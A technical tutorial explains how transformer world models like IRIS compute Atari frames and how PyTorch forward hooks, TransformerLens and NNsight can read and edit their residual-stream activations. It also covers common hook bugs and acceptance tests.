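# Activation hooks and external interventions in trained transformer world models

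## What a transformer world model computes

A world model is a neural network trained to predict the next states of an environment, usually from past observations and actions. Reinforcement-learning researchers use world models to train agents in simulated games when real ones are slow or costly. Many recent world models are transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer computes many intermediate vectors, called activations, between its input and its prediction. An outside program can read and overwrite these vectors during a run using forward hooks, which are functions that run each time a chosen part of the network produces its output. This changes the prediction without changing the weights or source code. For example, in a model of the Atari game Breakout, someone might try to move the ball by changing a few hundred numbers in the activations, then check whether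 the simulated game continues from the new position.

### The parts of a world model

In model-based reinforcement learning, "world model" often means a learned transition function $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ together with a reward predictor $R(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$, where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action and $r$ the reward (Zidan, Pan et al., *World Models*, 2026). Elsewhere, people use the term more broadly for general-purpose simulators, and they disagree about whether video generators such as OpenAI's Sora qualify.

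A list of parts is more useful than either definition for attaching tools to such a network. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) requires an encoder, which turns an observation into an internal code; a transition, which advances the internal state and may take an action as input; a starting state; and a way to sample codes. The optional parts are a decoder that turns codes back into frames, a reward output, and an output for whether the episode continues. A policy and a value estimate are also optional, though they belong to the agent more than to the simulated world.

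The same parts can run in two modes. Given a recording of real play, the encoder processes each new observation $o_t$ and draws the code from $q(z_t \mid o_t, s_{t-1})$, so the model can use each real frame to correct earlier errors. Without new observations, the model draws the code from its own prediction, $p(z_t \mid s_t)$, and feeds it back in as if it were an observation. Repeating this step produces a rollout, which much of the literature calls imagination, though Challagundla and colleagues use "rollout" for both modes. In a rollout, the model's errors feed into later predictions, as do any changes an edit has made to a predicted frame.

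### IRIS, from action to picture

*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduced IRIS. It gets 100,000 actions in the real game, about two hours of play, and its agent then learns entirely in rollouts. Newer world models are more accurate, but the parts of IRIS are easy to tell apart, and its code and pretrained weights are published under the paper's title (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2023). Breakout also suits IRIS, whose agent averaged 83.7 points there, compared with 30.5 for human players. In the imagined game, the model predicts a reward when a brick breaks, and the brick disappears from later frames. If the agent misses the ball, the model predicts the end of the episode.

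A discrete autoencoder handles the pictures. A 64×64 colour frame holds 12,288 numbers, which a convolutional network reduces to a 4×4 grid of vectors. The autoencoder also has a codebook, a table of 512 learned vectors $e_i$. For each grid cell $k$ it finds the codebook entry nearest to the cell's vector $y^k$ and keeps only the index of that entry:

$$z^k = \arg\min_i \lVert y^k - e_i \rVert_2$$

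That index is a token. The whole frame becomes sixteen integers, or 144 bits, and a second convolutional network, the decoder, draws a picture from them. Compressing a frame this much loses information. In the game Alien, Micheli and colleagues found that using sixteen tokens often erased the player or switched colours, and that using 64 tokens per frame fixed this. The decoder also limits what edits can do, because no change inside the transformer can put the Breakout ball somewhere the decoder can't draw it.

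Each token corresponds roughly to a 16×16-pixel tile, but the encoder's self-attention layers can make any cell's vector depend on the whole frame, so a token may change because something moved elsewhere.

The transformer processes these tokens in order. Each time step has sixteen frame tokens followed by one action token, and a sequence can hold up to 20 time steps, or 340 positions. The transformer has 10 layers (also called blocks), with 4 attention heads in each, and a width of 256, so every position carries a vector of 256 numbers. The initial vectors come from the transformer's own embedding tables, one for frame tokens and one for actions. The codebook vectors never enter the transformer, so a direction found in the codebook doesn't necessarily mean anything there.

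One imagined Breakout frame then comes about as follows.

1. The decoder draws the current frame from its sixteen tokens, and the policy, a separate network, receives the picture and picks an action, say "left".
2. The program appends the action token and runs the ten layers. From the vector at the action's position, output heads predict the reward, whether the episode ends, and a score (a logit) for each of the 512 possible values of the next frame's first token.
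3. The program turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random and appends it.
4. The transformer runs again to predict the second token, now with the first as part of its input, and continues in this way until there are sixteen.
5. The decoder draws the new frame, the policy receives it, and the cycle repeats, for 20 steps in the published set-up or until the model predicts the end of the episode.

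Step 3 makes rollouts random. Micheli and colleagues started four rollouts from the same KungFuMaster frame, which showed only the player, and got different numbers and types of enemies each time. Two unedited Breakout rollouts can also diverge, so a difference between an edited run and an unedited one doesn't by itself show that the edit caused it.

The ball's position reaches the picture only through the tokens chosen in step 4. Moving the ball from one cell to another generally requires changing at least two tokens, one for the cell it leaves and one for the cell it enters. The later token is sampled conditional on the earlier one, so a well-trained model should make a second ball unlikely once the first is in place. The ball's direction of travel is even harder to locate, because a single frame does not show it and the transformer has to compute it from earlier frames.

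### The residual stream

Each of the ten blocks contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. Neither replaces the vector it receives. Each adds something to it. Writing $x_l$ for the vector at one position as it enters block $l$, and LN for layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread:

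$$h_l = x_l + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x_l))$$

$$x_{l+1} = h_l + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h_l))$$

or, in one line, $x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{attention} + \text{MLP}$. (The notation hides one thing: attention also takes in the normalised vectors of earlier positions.) The running vector $x_l$ is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have written.

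The stream is a plain sum only because of where the normalisation sits. IRIS, like GPT-2, normalises the input to each layer and leaves the stream itself alone, with one more normalisation before the outputs. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang et al., 2020) calls this pre-LN and contrasts it with the original transformer's post-LN, $x_{l+1} = \mathrm{LN}(h_l + \mathrm{MLP}(h_l))$ with $h_l = \mathrm{LN}(x_l + \mathrm{Attn}(x_l))$. Post-LN normalises the accumulated vector twice per block. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) points out that, in a post-LN chess network, an intermediate vector therefore has to pass through all the remaining normalisations before it is comparable with the output.

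*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that the hidden states of a pre-LN transformer can grow exponentially over the layers. When they do, an edit of fixed length has less effect at later layers, because each layer normalises its input. The size of an edit is therefore meaningful mainly relative to the size of the residual stream at that layer.

IRIS has eleven such vectors per position: the embedding and the result of each block. They make a natural place to read and edit, mainly because everything the later blocks receive from their own position has to pass through those 256 numbers. An attention head's output or an MLP neuron is only one contribution among many. Adding a vector is also the operation that the blocks themselves perform. If a program adds $v$ to $x_5$, the final vector becomes

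$$x'_{10} = x_5 + v + \sum_{l=5}^{9} (\text{attention}'_l + \text{MLP}'_l)$$

where the primes mark outputs that may have changed in response. The added vector travels all the way to the output unless a later layer writes something that cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues did find hints of neurons and heads that clear information out of the stream.

The bottleneck holds for one position, but attention can fetch information from any earlier one. If several positions carry the ball's location and only one is edited, later layers can still read the other copies. The individual coordinates also need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues observe that if the whole stream were rotated, along with the weights that read and write it, the model would behave identically. So there is no reason to expect any one of the 256 coordinates to encode the ball's location. If the location is encoded in a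 simple form, it is more likely a direction that mixes many coordinates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses, whereas neurons and heads are parts of the architecture.

### Discrete tokens, embeddings and diffusion

However large an edit is, IRIS still chooses each token from 512 codebook entries. A small edit may change the probabilities but leave the same sixteen tokens, so the decoded picture is identical. A larger edit abruptly changes part of the picture. IRIS draws its tokens one by one, but other token models do not. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) presents EMERALD, which predicts all the tokens of a frame in parallel and then redraws the least certain ones over a few passes. An edit to that predictor would affect every token in the frame at once,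 and a later pass could undo it.

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed, predict the embedding of what comes next. This embedding is a continuous vector that isn't rounded to a codebook entry, so a small edit can produce a small change in the prediction. That change is hard to see in I-JEPA, the example that Challagundla and colleagues work through, because the model has no decoder to turn the prediction into an image. A researcher must train a separate readout or compare the prediction with embeddings of real images. I-JEPA also doesn't take actions as input, whereas Meta's V-JEPA 2 has been used for robot planning.

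A diffusion transformer starts a frame as noise and cleans it up over several passes. Overworld's *Source code for world_engine.model.world_model* describes one that denoises each frame given all previous frames, a text prompt, the player's controller input and the current noise level. The same layer runs several times for each frame, on inputs that range from mostly noise to nearly finished. Anyone who edits its activations has to choose which passes to edit, and a direction that represents ball position in late passes might mean nothing in early ones. DIAMOND, a diffusion world model that simulates Atari games in as few as three denoising steps, uses a convolutional U-Net instead of a transformer.

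### Two senses of "world model"

All of these networks are world models because they were trained to simulate. Researchers also use the term for a sequence model that tracks a world internally, even though it was trained only to continue sequences. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves. A probe (a small model trained to read off a known quantity) can recover the board from its activations. A more recent example is a network that *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) calls TaxiGPT. It predicts the next turn of a random walk through Manhattan from the origin, the destination and the turns so far, without ever having received a map.

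How researchers can check an edit depends on what the model outputs. A simulator outputs the next observation, so if an edit moves a ball, the next frame should show the ball in its new position. A move predictor doesn't output its board or map, so researchers have to check whether the moves it predicts fit the edited position.

The difference between the two is smaller than it looks, though, because IRIS also never received the ball's coordinates, only frames, actions, rewards and episode ends. Calling a network a "simulator" describes what it was trained for, not whether anything inside it corresponds to a ball. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) trains a transformer on Rayworld, a toy world of two moving discs seen as one-dimensional frames. The transformer appears to predict by shifting its recent frames and refining a rendering of the next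 one, without forming a single abstract record of where the discs are.

To answer questions like this, researchers intervene as well as observe. Outputs alone can mislead. TaxiGPT makes legal turns 99% of the time, yet when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from its routes in 2024, the result looked so little like Manhattan that they concluded the model had not learned the city. Beckmann and colleagues could decode 99.6% of intersections from inside the model with at least 90% accuracy. But a probe may pick up information that the model never uses, so they changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination and checked whether the next predicted turn led to the destination. It did in at least one test scene for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. This criterion is lenient, but a map that the model didn't use would be unlikely to meet it. Brodjian and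 colleagues got the opposite result in Rayworld, where probes read the discs' positions well but edits along the probes' directions failed to produce the right next frame.

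## Writing a hook that reads or replaces the residual stream

The IRIS code uses PyTorch, a Python library that represents a neural network as a tree of objects called modules. The transformer, each of its ten blocks, and every linear layer inside a block are modules. A programmer can attach a hook to any module, even one that someone else wrote (PyTorch's *Modules*, 2026), so reading $x_5$ in IRIS takes a few lines of code in a separate file.

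### What happens when a module runs

Every module has a `forward()` method that does its computation. Ordinary code doesn't use that method directly. It calls the module as if it were a function, `block(x)`, and Python passes the call to a wrapper named `__call__`. *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, gives the order of events. Leaving out the bookkeeping for gradients, it is:

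1. `__call__` runs the module's forward pre-hooks. Each receives the inputs and may replace them.
2. It runs `forward()` on the inputs.
3. It runs the forward hooks. Each receives the inputs and the output, and may replace the output.
4. It hands the output back to the code that made the call.

In steps 1 and 3, the hook's return value determines whether it changes the run. If the hook returns `None`, PyTorch keeps the current value. Any other return value replaces it, and the rest of the network computes with the replacement. A Python function without a return statement returns `None`, so a hook that only makes a copy doesn't change the run. When a module has several hooks, PyTorch normally runs them in the order they were registered, and each receives the value left by the previous one. A recording hook must therefore run after an editing hook to capture the edit.

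Registering a hook returns a handle, and `handle.remove()` detaches the hook. PyTorch's demonstration runs one small linear layer without hooks, then with a pre-hook that adds 1 to the input, then with a forward hook as well, and finally with both removed. The output changes as each hook is added, then returns to its original values.

The kind of hook determines which residual stream vector the program receives. Python counts the blocks from zero, so a pre-hook on `blocks[5]` receives $x_5$, the stream before that block, and a forward hook on `blocks[5]` receives $x_6$, the stream after it. A forward hook on `blocks[4]` also receives $x_5$, because IRIS passes each block's output straight to the next block. Either kind of hook can therefore access every vector except the first and last. $x_0$ needs a pre-hook on `blocks[0]`, and $x_{10}$ needs a forward hook on `blocks[9]`. The transformer's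 own output cannot be used in place of $x_{10}$, because the final normalisation has already rescaled it.

It is easy to be off by one layer when reproducing published work. For example, *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) edits the "layer-5 hidden states" of IRIS on Breakout, which could mean either $x_5$ or $x_6$.

### A reading hook and an adding hook

The code below defines both hooks for $x_5$ and runs the first.

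```python
import torch

transformer = world_model.transformer
transformer.eval()                     # switch dropout off
saved = []

def read(module, inputs, output):
    # output is x_5, with shape (batch, positions, 256)
    saved.append(output.detach().clone())
    # no return statement, so the run continues unchanged

def add(module, inputs, output):
    edited = output.clone()            # leave the original intact
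    edited[:, -1] += v                 # v holds 256 numbers
    return edited                      # blocks[5] receives this instead

handle = transformer.blocks[4].register_forward_hook(read)   # or add
with torch.no_grad():                  # build no gradient graph
    result = transformer(sequence)     # sequence: the embedded tokens
handle.remove()
```

The `eval()` line turns off dropout, which in IRIS sets a random tenth of the values to zero at several places in the network. PyTorch modules start in training mode, where dropout is active, so without this line two runs on the same input would differ even with no hook attached.

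Zhang used an edit of the same form, $h' = h + \alpha \hat{w}$, where $\hat{w}$ is a direction of length 1 taken from a probe and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the code, `v` is $\alpha \hat{w}$. The hook works the same way whichever direction is added.

In a full IRIS sequence of 340 positions, with positions, time steps and grid cells all counted from zero, cell $k$ of the frame at step $t$ is at position $17t + k$ and the action is at $17t + 16$. The index `-1` therefore selects position 339, the final action. An edit to $x_5$ there directly affects the next frame's first token, but affects the other fifteen only through attention and through that first token.

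### How much there is to store

For one sequence, $x_5$ is a tensor of shape (1, 340, 256). Saving the stream after all ten blocks, at 4 bytes per number, takes

$$20 \times 17 \times 256 \times 10 \times 4 = 3{,}481{,}600 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 3.5 MB. The embedding $x_0$ would add another tenth.

That is little memory for one sequence, but the total grows quickly. Micheli and colleagues train the agent on batches of 64, and saving everything for 64 full sequences takes 223 MB. Zhang probed 10,000 frames per game. Saving all seventeen positions for that many time steps takes 1.7 GB, and saving a separate 20-step history for each time step takes 35 GB. Attention patterns take over five times as much memory as the stream. With 4 heads per layer, each producing a 340 × 340 table, the ten layers need 18.5 MB per sequence.

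A reading hook should select what it needs before saving, for example with `output[:, -1].detach().clone()`. The `clone()` is needed because a PyTorch slice is a view of the larger tensor, and saving the slice without copying it keeps all 340 positions in memory.

### Hooks that never run

PyTorch gives no warning when a hook never runs. The only symptom is an empty list or an edit with no effect, which is easy to mistake for a finding about the model.

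The simplest reason a hook doesn't run is that code calls `block.forward(x)` directly, which skips `__call__` and with it every hook. Calling a module's other methods also skips its hooks. In Overworld's *Source code for world_engine.model.kv_cache*, each layer's key-value cache (the stored attention data from earlier positions) is a module, but the attention layer uses it through a method called `upsert`, so a forward hook on the cache doesn't run. Hooks on containers can fail for a similar reason. IRIS keeps its blocks in a `ModuleList`, and the transformer loops over the list and calls each block but never the list itself, so a forward hook on the list doesn't run.

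A less obvious case is a module whose weights the network uses without calling the module. Overworld has a layer, `MLPFusion`, that mixes the player's controller input into the frame. It contains a small MLP with two linear layers, but `MLPFusion` multiplies by their weight matrices directly instead of calling them. The MLP and both linear layers appear in `named_modules()`, and registering hooks on them raises no error, but those hooks will not run. A hook on `MLPFusion` itself will.

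A program can find out which modules actually run by registering one global hook for all of them. If the hook prints each module's type, predicting a single frame produces a complete log. According to PyTorch's reference page for *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, this adds global state and is only for debugging and profiling, so the program should remove the hook right afterwards.

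### Values that belong to no module

Some values have no hook point because the code computes them in an ordinary line of Python, such as $h_l = x_l + \text{attention}$ in an IRIS block. A program can still read $h_l$ with a pre-hook on `ln2`, the normalisation before the MLP, which takes $h_l$ as input. Replacing $h_l$ there is a mistake because it changes only what the MLP receives. The original $h_l$ still goes into the next sum, so the edit works only in part. To change $h_l$ itself, a program can add $v$ to the output of the attention module, `blocks[l].attn`, so that the block computes $x_l + \text{attention} + v = h_l + v$.

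Whether a hook can access the attention pattern depends on how the attention code is written. IRIS computes the pattern in separate steps and passes it through a dropout module called `attn_drop`. In evaluation mode that module does nothing, so it is a convenient place to read or replace the pattern. Overworld's *Source code for world_engine.model.attn* instead uses `flex_attention`, a fused operation that takes queries, keys and values and returns only the result, so no hook can capture the pattern and the program has to recompute it from the queries and keys.

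All of Overworld's blocks share a single `rope` object, the module that encodes position in the queries and keys. A forward hook placed on "the `rope` of block 5" to collect that block's queries and keys therefore runs for every block, and twice in each, once for the queries and once for the keys. As a result, it saves far too many tensors.

### Hooks that receive something unexpected

An IRIS block returns a single tensor. Many other transformer blocks return a tuple, and Overworld's contains two tensors, the residual stream and attention values that later layers reuse. An adding hook written for IRIS fails on Overworld's blocks because a tuple has no `clone()`. If the hook picks out the stream but returns only that, the loop then fails when it tries to unpack one tensor into two. The hook has to return a tuple containing both the edited stream and the attention values. On IRIS, `output[0]`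 selects the first sequence of the batch, so a reading hook that begins with it saves only one sequence out of 64, without raising an error.

A hook can also change the residual stream's number format. In Overworld's *Source code for world_engine.world_engine*, the default format is bfloat16, which uses 16 bits per number. If `v` is 32-bit, `output + v` produces a 32-bit stream, which typically causes an error in the next linear layer. Using the in-place `+=` on a copy, as in the code above, keeps the original format.

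By default, a hook receives only the arguments that the caller passes by position, not keyword arguments. IRIS passes the cache by position, so the hook receives it as `inputs[1]`. Overworld passes it as `kv_cache=kv_cache`, so the hook doesn't receive it unless it is registered with `with_kwargs=True`. With that option, the hook takes four arguments, `(module, args, kwargs, output)`, according to the PyTorch description that Deepchecks, a model-testing library, reproduces. A hook also doesn't receive arguments that the caller leaves at their defaults. That probably explains the problem in the forum thread *PyTorch forward hook cannot capture all input variables*, whose author guessed that PyTorch was dropping arguments with a default of `None`. When the author passed three arguments by position, the hook received all three, including one that was `None`.

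Pre-hooks have a related fault that affects IRIS. If a pre-hook returns a single value, PyTorch wraps it in a tuple and uses that as the complete set of positional inputs. This rule appears in the pre-hook description that Typhon, another Python library, inherits from PyTorch. An IRIS block takes two inputs, the stream and the cache, so a pre-hook that returns only the edited stream discards the cache. The block then defaults to no cache, and its attention covers only the positions in the current call. No error message appears, and a test on a full sequence passes because it uses no cache, but the rollout then degrades for no visible reason. The pre-hook should return `(edited, *inputs[1:])`.

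### One position at a time

During a rollout, the key-value cache spares the model from recomputing earlier positions, so a hook receives a long series of tensors of shape (batch, 1, 256) instead of one tensor with 340 positions. An edit at `[:, 16]` then fails with an index error. An edit at `[:, -1]`, which changed a single position in a full sequence, raises no error but now applies at every position of the rollout, so its effect is much stronger and messier than in the single-frame test.

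The hook therefore needs to know where it is. In IRIS it can work this out from the cache, which by the time a forward hook runs already includes the current call:

```python
def add_at(module, inputs, output):
    n = output.shape[1]                    # positions in this call
    first = inputs[1].shape[2] - n         # position of the first one
    if first <= target < first + n:
        output = output.clone()
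        output[:, target - first] += v
    return output
```

Position numbers can also repeat. For interactive play, Micheli and colleagues flush the transformer's memory every 20 frames, which restarts the count from zero. A hook that targets position 16, the first action, would fire again after each flush. A separate flag that records whether the edit has already happened prevents this. Whether an edit at one position persists in later frames depends on what the cache retains.

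### Saved tensors that change or pile up

A saved tensor is a reference to memory that the model may later overwrite. Overworld's cache keeps one fixed buffer per layer, writes each new frame into it and returns views of it. A program that saves those views for twenty frames ends up with twenty references to the same buffer, all showing its latest contents. One sign of this problem is that supposedly different frames are exactly equal. Overworld's own rollout code clones each denoised frame before it runs the next pass. Calling `detach()` alone doesn't help, because the detached tensor shares its memory with the original.

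`detach()` cuts a tensor's link to the gradient graph, PyTorch's record of how it computed the tensor. Without it, if gradients are on, each saved activation keeps in memory the part of the graph that produced it, including attention patterns and MLP activations from earlier layers. Memory use then climbs with every frame until the program crashes. Running the model under `torch.no_grad()` avoids building the graph.

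Overworld generates frames in `torch.inference_mode()`. Tensors created in that mode can't be used in later gradient calculations, so training a probe on them by gradient descent raises an error. Cloning the saved tensors after leaving inference mode avoids the error.

### Compiled models

`torch.compile` translates a model's Python code into a faster program the first time it runs. IRIS isn't affected unless someone compiles it, since Micheli and colleagues developed it with PyTorch 1.11, which predates both `torch.compile` and `with_kwargs`. The problem does affect newer world models. Overworld, for example, compiles both the passes that denoise a frame and the pass that stores it in the cache.

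Early versions of `torch.compile` ignored hooks. *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023; last updated January 2026) describes the current behaviour. The compiler traces through `__call__` and includes any forward hooks and pre-hooks it finds there. Hooks work if the user installs them before compiling and doesn't change them afterwards. By default, the compiled code doesn't detect later changes, so a hook added after compiling never runs, and a removed hook can keep editing the residual stream because the compiled code still contains it.

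PyTorch leaves out the guards on hooks to save time. Guards are tests that check a compiled program's assumptions about its inputs and surroundings. According to *Inside torch.compile Guards* (Jain, 2025), PyTorch rechecks the guards on every call and recompiles if one fails. Setting `torch._dynamo.config.skip_nnmodule_hook_guards = False` restores the hook guards, so the model recompiles when its hooks change, but it runs more slowly.

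The compiler can't translate some hooks, such as those that run arbitrary C code. In the forum thread *Hooks, dynamo, and unsupported builtins*, a user got such hooks to work by marking them with `@torch._dynamo.disable`, which makes them run as ordinary Python between compiled pieces. This won't work for Overworld, because its `fullgraph=True` setting forbids such breaks. For experiments, it is usually best to turn compilation off and accept the slower speed. In recent PyTorch versions, `torch.compiler.set_stance("force_eager")` does this.

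### Hooks left attached

Rerunning a notebook cell that registers `add` puts a second hook on the block, and both hooks add $v$. The variable `handle` now refers only to the second, so `handle.remove()` leaves the first in place. A hook also stays in place if a run crashes before the line that removes it. Typical symptoms are an effect that doubles between two identical runs and a "baseline" that no longer matches earlier ones.

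A `with` statement prevents most of this, because the handle removes its hook when the block of code ends, even after an error:

```python
with transformer.blocks[4].register_forward_hook(add):
    result = transformer(sequence)
```

If a model may have leftover hooks, `len(block._forward_hooks)` gives the number of forward hooks still registered on a block. Hook libraries handle some of this bookkeeping, but the same faults can still occur when using them.

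### Four acceptance tests

Most of these faults produce plausible numbers, so it makes sense to test the hook before using it on the ball. In the code below, `run()` feeds the model a fixed token sequence and returns its logits.

```python
def identity(module, inputs, output):
    return output.clone()

def zero(module, inputs, output):
    return torch.zeros_like(output)

block = transformer.blocks[4]
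baseline = run()
with block.register_forward_hook(identity):
    assert torch.equal(run(), baseline)
with block.register_forward_hook(zero):
    assert not torch.allclose(run(), baseline)
assert torch.equal(run(), baseline)       # after removal
```

An identity hook returns an exact copy of what it received, so the logits must not change. If they do, the likely causes are dropout, an earlier hook that is still attached, or a return value in the wrong form. The test is also worth running with the real editing hook and `v` set to zero, because that checks the indexing. It should pass in a cached rollout too, and a pre-hook that loses the cache would fail there. The hooked and unhooked rollouts need the same random seed. Some GPU operations vary slightly between identical runs, so if two unhooked runs already differ, the comparison needs a small tolerance.

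The zeroing hook must change the output. The intended edit is a poor test of whether the hook works, because a working edit can have an effect so small that it would be hard to tell the edit from a broken one. When Zhang moved the IRIS activations along the ball's direction with $\alpha = 40$, the predicted token probabilities changed by a KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of only 0.002.

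If a hook sets $x_5$ to zero at every position of a full IRIS sequence, the transformer's output must be the same at all 340 positions, up to rounding. Every position then holds the same vector, the later blocks apply the same operations at every position, and attention among identical vectors returns the same result everywhere. If the output varies, the hook has not zeroed the whole stream, perhaps only the MLP's contribution.

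Next, a counter inside the hook can record how many times the hook is called. A cached IRIS rollout that feeds in one token at a time should produce 17 calls per imagined frame, one for the action and one for each of the sixteen frame tokens. The last call isn't needed to predict the current frame, but it stores the sixteenth token in the cache for later frames. A loop that sent this token together with the next action would need only 16 calls, so the expected number has to come from the rollout code. The starting frame adds one call with sixteen positions. A count of zero means the hook never runs, and 34 per frame suggests it is attached twice.

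The number of times a hook runs per frame in Overworld's model depends on the model's list of noise levels. With $n$ levels, each block runs $n - 1$ times to denoise the frame and once more to store it, so a hook on a block should run $n$ times. Counting these calls is safest with compilation off.

The last line of the code repeats the baseline after both hooks are removed. On a compiled model, this test is the most likely to fail, and it should run in the same session as the edit because restarting the program would clear the leftover hook it is meant to detect.

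## Driving the model from an outside program

A hook changes the function IRIS computes without changing its source files or weights. If $b$ is the model's first five blocks and $g$ is everything after them, the released model computes $g(b(s))$ for an input sequence $s$. With a hook on `blocks[4]` that adds $v$ at every position, it computes $g(b(s) + v)$. Adding $v$ to the bias of that block's last linear layer, which changes 256 weights, would produce the same function without a hook. The advantage of a hook is that a program can limit the edit to one position or time step and remove it afterwards.

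The hooks are therefore part of the experiment, and anyone who wants to repeat it needs them as well as the checkpoint. They are easy to lose. PyTorch's `state_dict()`, the usual way to save a model, doesn't contain them, so a checksum of the saved weights comes out the same with or without the edit. For an edit to the Breakout ball, a usable record might look like this:

```python
record = {
    "weights": "<sha256 of the checkpoint>",
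    "code": "<git commit of the IRIS repository>",
    "versions": {"python": "...", "torch": "..."},
    "hooks": [{"module": "transformer.blocks.4", "stage": "output",
               "positions": "85-101", "operation": "add",
               "vector": "ball_right.pt", "alpha": 40}],
    "seed": 0, "dtype": "float32", "compiled": False,
}
```

A program can list a model's hooks by going through `named_modules()` and checking each module's `_forward_hooks` and `_forward_pre_hooks`. This is safer than relying on a written list of the hooks that should be there. With *pyvene*, a library by Wu, Geiger and colleagues, the user writes the intervention as a configuration and can share the edited model with others.

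Library versions belong in the record because an update can change what a hook does. In version 4.54 of Transformers, the Hugging Face library that holds most open language models, the layers of Qwen and Llama models began returning a tensor instead of a tuple. Existing hooks that took `output[0]` then selected only the first sequence in the batch. Dumas reports in *nnterp* (2025) that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

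### Rebuilt models and wrapped models

Raw hooks can only reach a module's inputs and outputs. TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda created for studying language models, gets around this by reimplementing the model in its `HookedTransformer` class, with a hook point at every value of interest. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a hook point is an identity module, which passes its input through unchanged, so an ordinary PyTorch forward hook on it can read or replace a value that would otherwise not be any module's input or output. Each hook point has a name, such as `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` for the residual stream after block 5, and the names are the same for every model in the library. The method `run_with_hooks` attaches hooks for one run and then removes them.

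But someone had to fit every new architecture into that one implementation. As Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0*, support for new models lagged behind the field, and any difference from the original could cause bugs. Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, instead uses `TransformerBridge` to run the original Hugging Face model, with an adapter for each architecture that maps the model's own modules onto common names. `HookedTransformer` still works, but the project plans to remove it in the next major version. Its acceptance tests are not running, so changes to its internals go in "essentially untested" at that level, according to TransformerLens' *Contributing*. Papers that used TransformerLens before 2026 generally ran rebuilt models rather than the originals.

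NNsight has wrapped original models from the start. Its current version, 0.8.4, dates from November 2026 and accepts any PyTorch module, including the IRIS transformer:

```python
from nnsight import NNsight

wrapped = NNsight(transformer)
with wrapped.trace(sequence):
    wrapped.blocks[4].output[:, -1] += v
    final = wrapped.blocks[9].output.save()
```

The user writes the edits in the order the model reaches them, and NNsight carries them out during the forward pass. Its `.source` feature gives access to values inside a module's `forward()` method, such as $h_l$, that have no module of their own. Dumas, whose library adds common names on top of NNsight, uses the feature to read attention patterns. The feature depends on how the model's code is written, and Dumas notes that renaming a variable in the model can break it. Reading attention patterns this way also requires a slower form of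 attention that computes them explicitly.

*NNsight and NDIF* describes how setting `remote=True` makes NNsight send the same edits to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that runs them on large models it has already loaded. The service is useful for language models that don't fit on a researcher's own machine. IRIS doesn't need it, because its ten blocks hold only about 8 million weights.

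| Route | What it can reach | Work needed for IRIS | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw PyTorch hooks | Inputs and outputs of modules that run | A few lines | Hooks that never run or stay attached |
| `HookedTransformer` | Every named hook point | Rebuild the transformer and convert its weights | The copy differs from the original |
| `TransformerBridge` | Named points over the original modules | Write an adapter | The adapter maps a name to the wrong module |
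| NNsight | Module inputs and outputs, and variables inside `forward()` | One line to wrap the model | Edits depend on details of the model's code |

For IRIS alone, raw hooks or NNsight are the sensible choice. The TransformerLens routes are useful mainly for running the same analysis on many language models. IRIS also has an autoencoder and a policy outside the transformer, and a program may need to edit more than one of these networks. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) presents a library for such composite systems, with reinforcement learning as one of its main uses.

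### Checking a rebuilt model against the released one

Some differences between a rebuilt model and the original are deliberate. By default, `HookedTransformer` merged the scale and shift of each normalisation into the next linear layer when it loaded a model. It also centred the weights that write to the residual stream, so that the coordinates of each residual vector average to zero, and centred the logits in the same way. None of this changes the predicted probabilities. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean anyway, and the softmax that turns logits into probabilities gives the same result when a constant is added to all of them.

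The activations do change, and this affects probes. Centring replaces each residual vector $x$ with $x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average of its coordinates and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. A probe with direction $w$ that someone trained on the original model then gives

$$w \cdot x - \bar{x} \sum_i w_i$$

instead of $w \cdot x$. The error varies from input to input unless the coordinates of $w$ happen to sum to zero. Adding a steering vector is safer, because the next normalisation removes the mean in both versions. The bridge keeps the original weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, so old TransformerLens code can give different activations after a move to version 3. TransformerLens calls this the biggest behavioural change of the release.

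Other differences come from rounding. In Mixtral, a language model that sends each token to a few of its "expert" subnetworks, a small error can change which experts it uses. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the absolute errors in Mixtral's half-precision logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. Small logit errors produce a KL divergence of roughly half their variance, or a few millionths here. That is hundreds of times less than the KL divergence of 0.002 that Zhang's edit produced in IRIS, so a mismatch of this size would not hide even that weak effect. Skipping the weight processing or using more precise numbers reduces the mismatch.

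To test a rebuilt IRIS, a researcher can run one recorded sequence through the original and the rebuilt version in 32-bit precision with dropout off. The comparison should use log-probabilities, because centring shifts the logits. If the outputs disagree, comparing the residual streams block by block, after subtracting each vector's mean, shows where the difference starts. Free-running rollouts are a poor test because a tiny difference can change a sampled token and make the two games diverge. The test should also include the intended edit, because the two versions can agree on ordinary inputs but disagree on an activation that neither normally produces.

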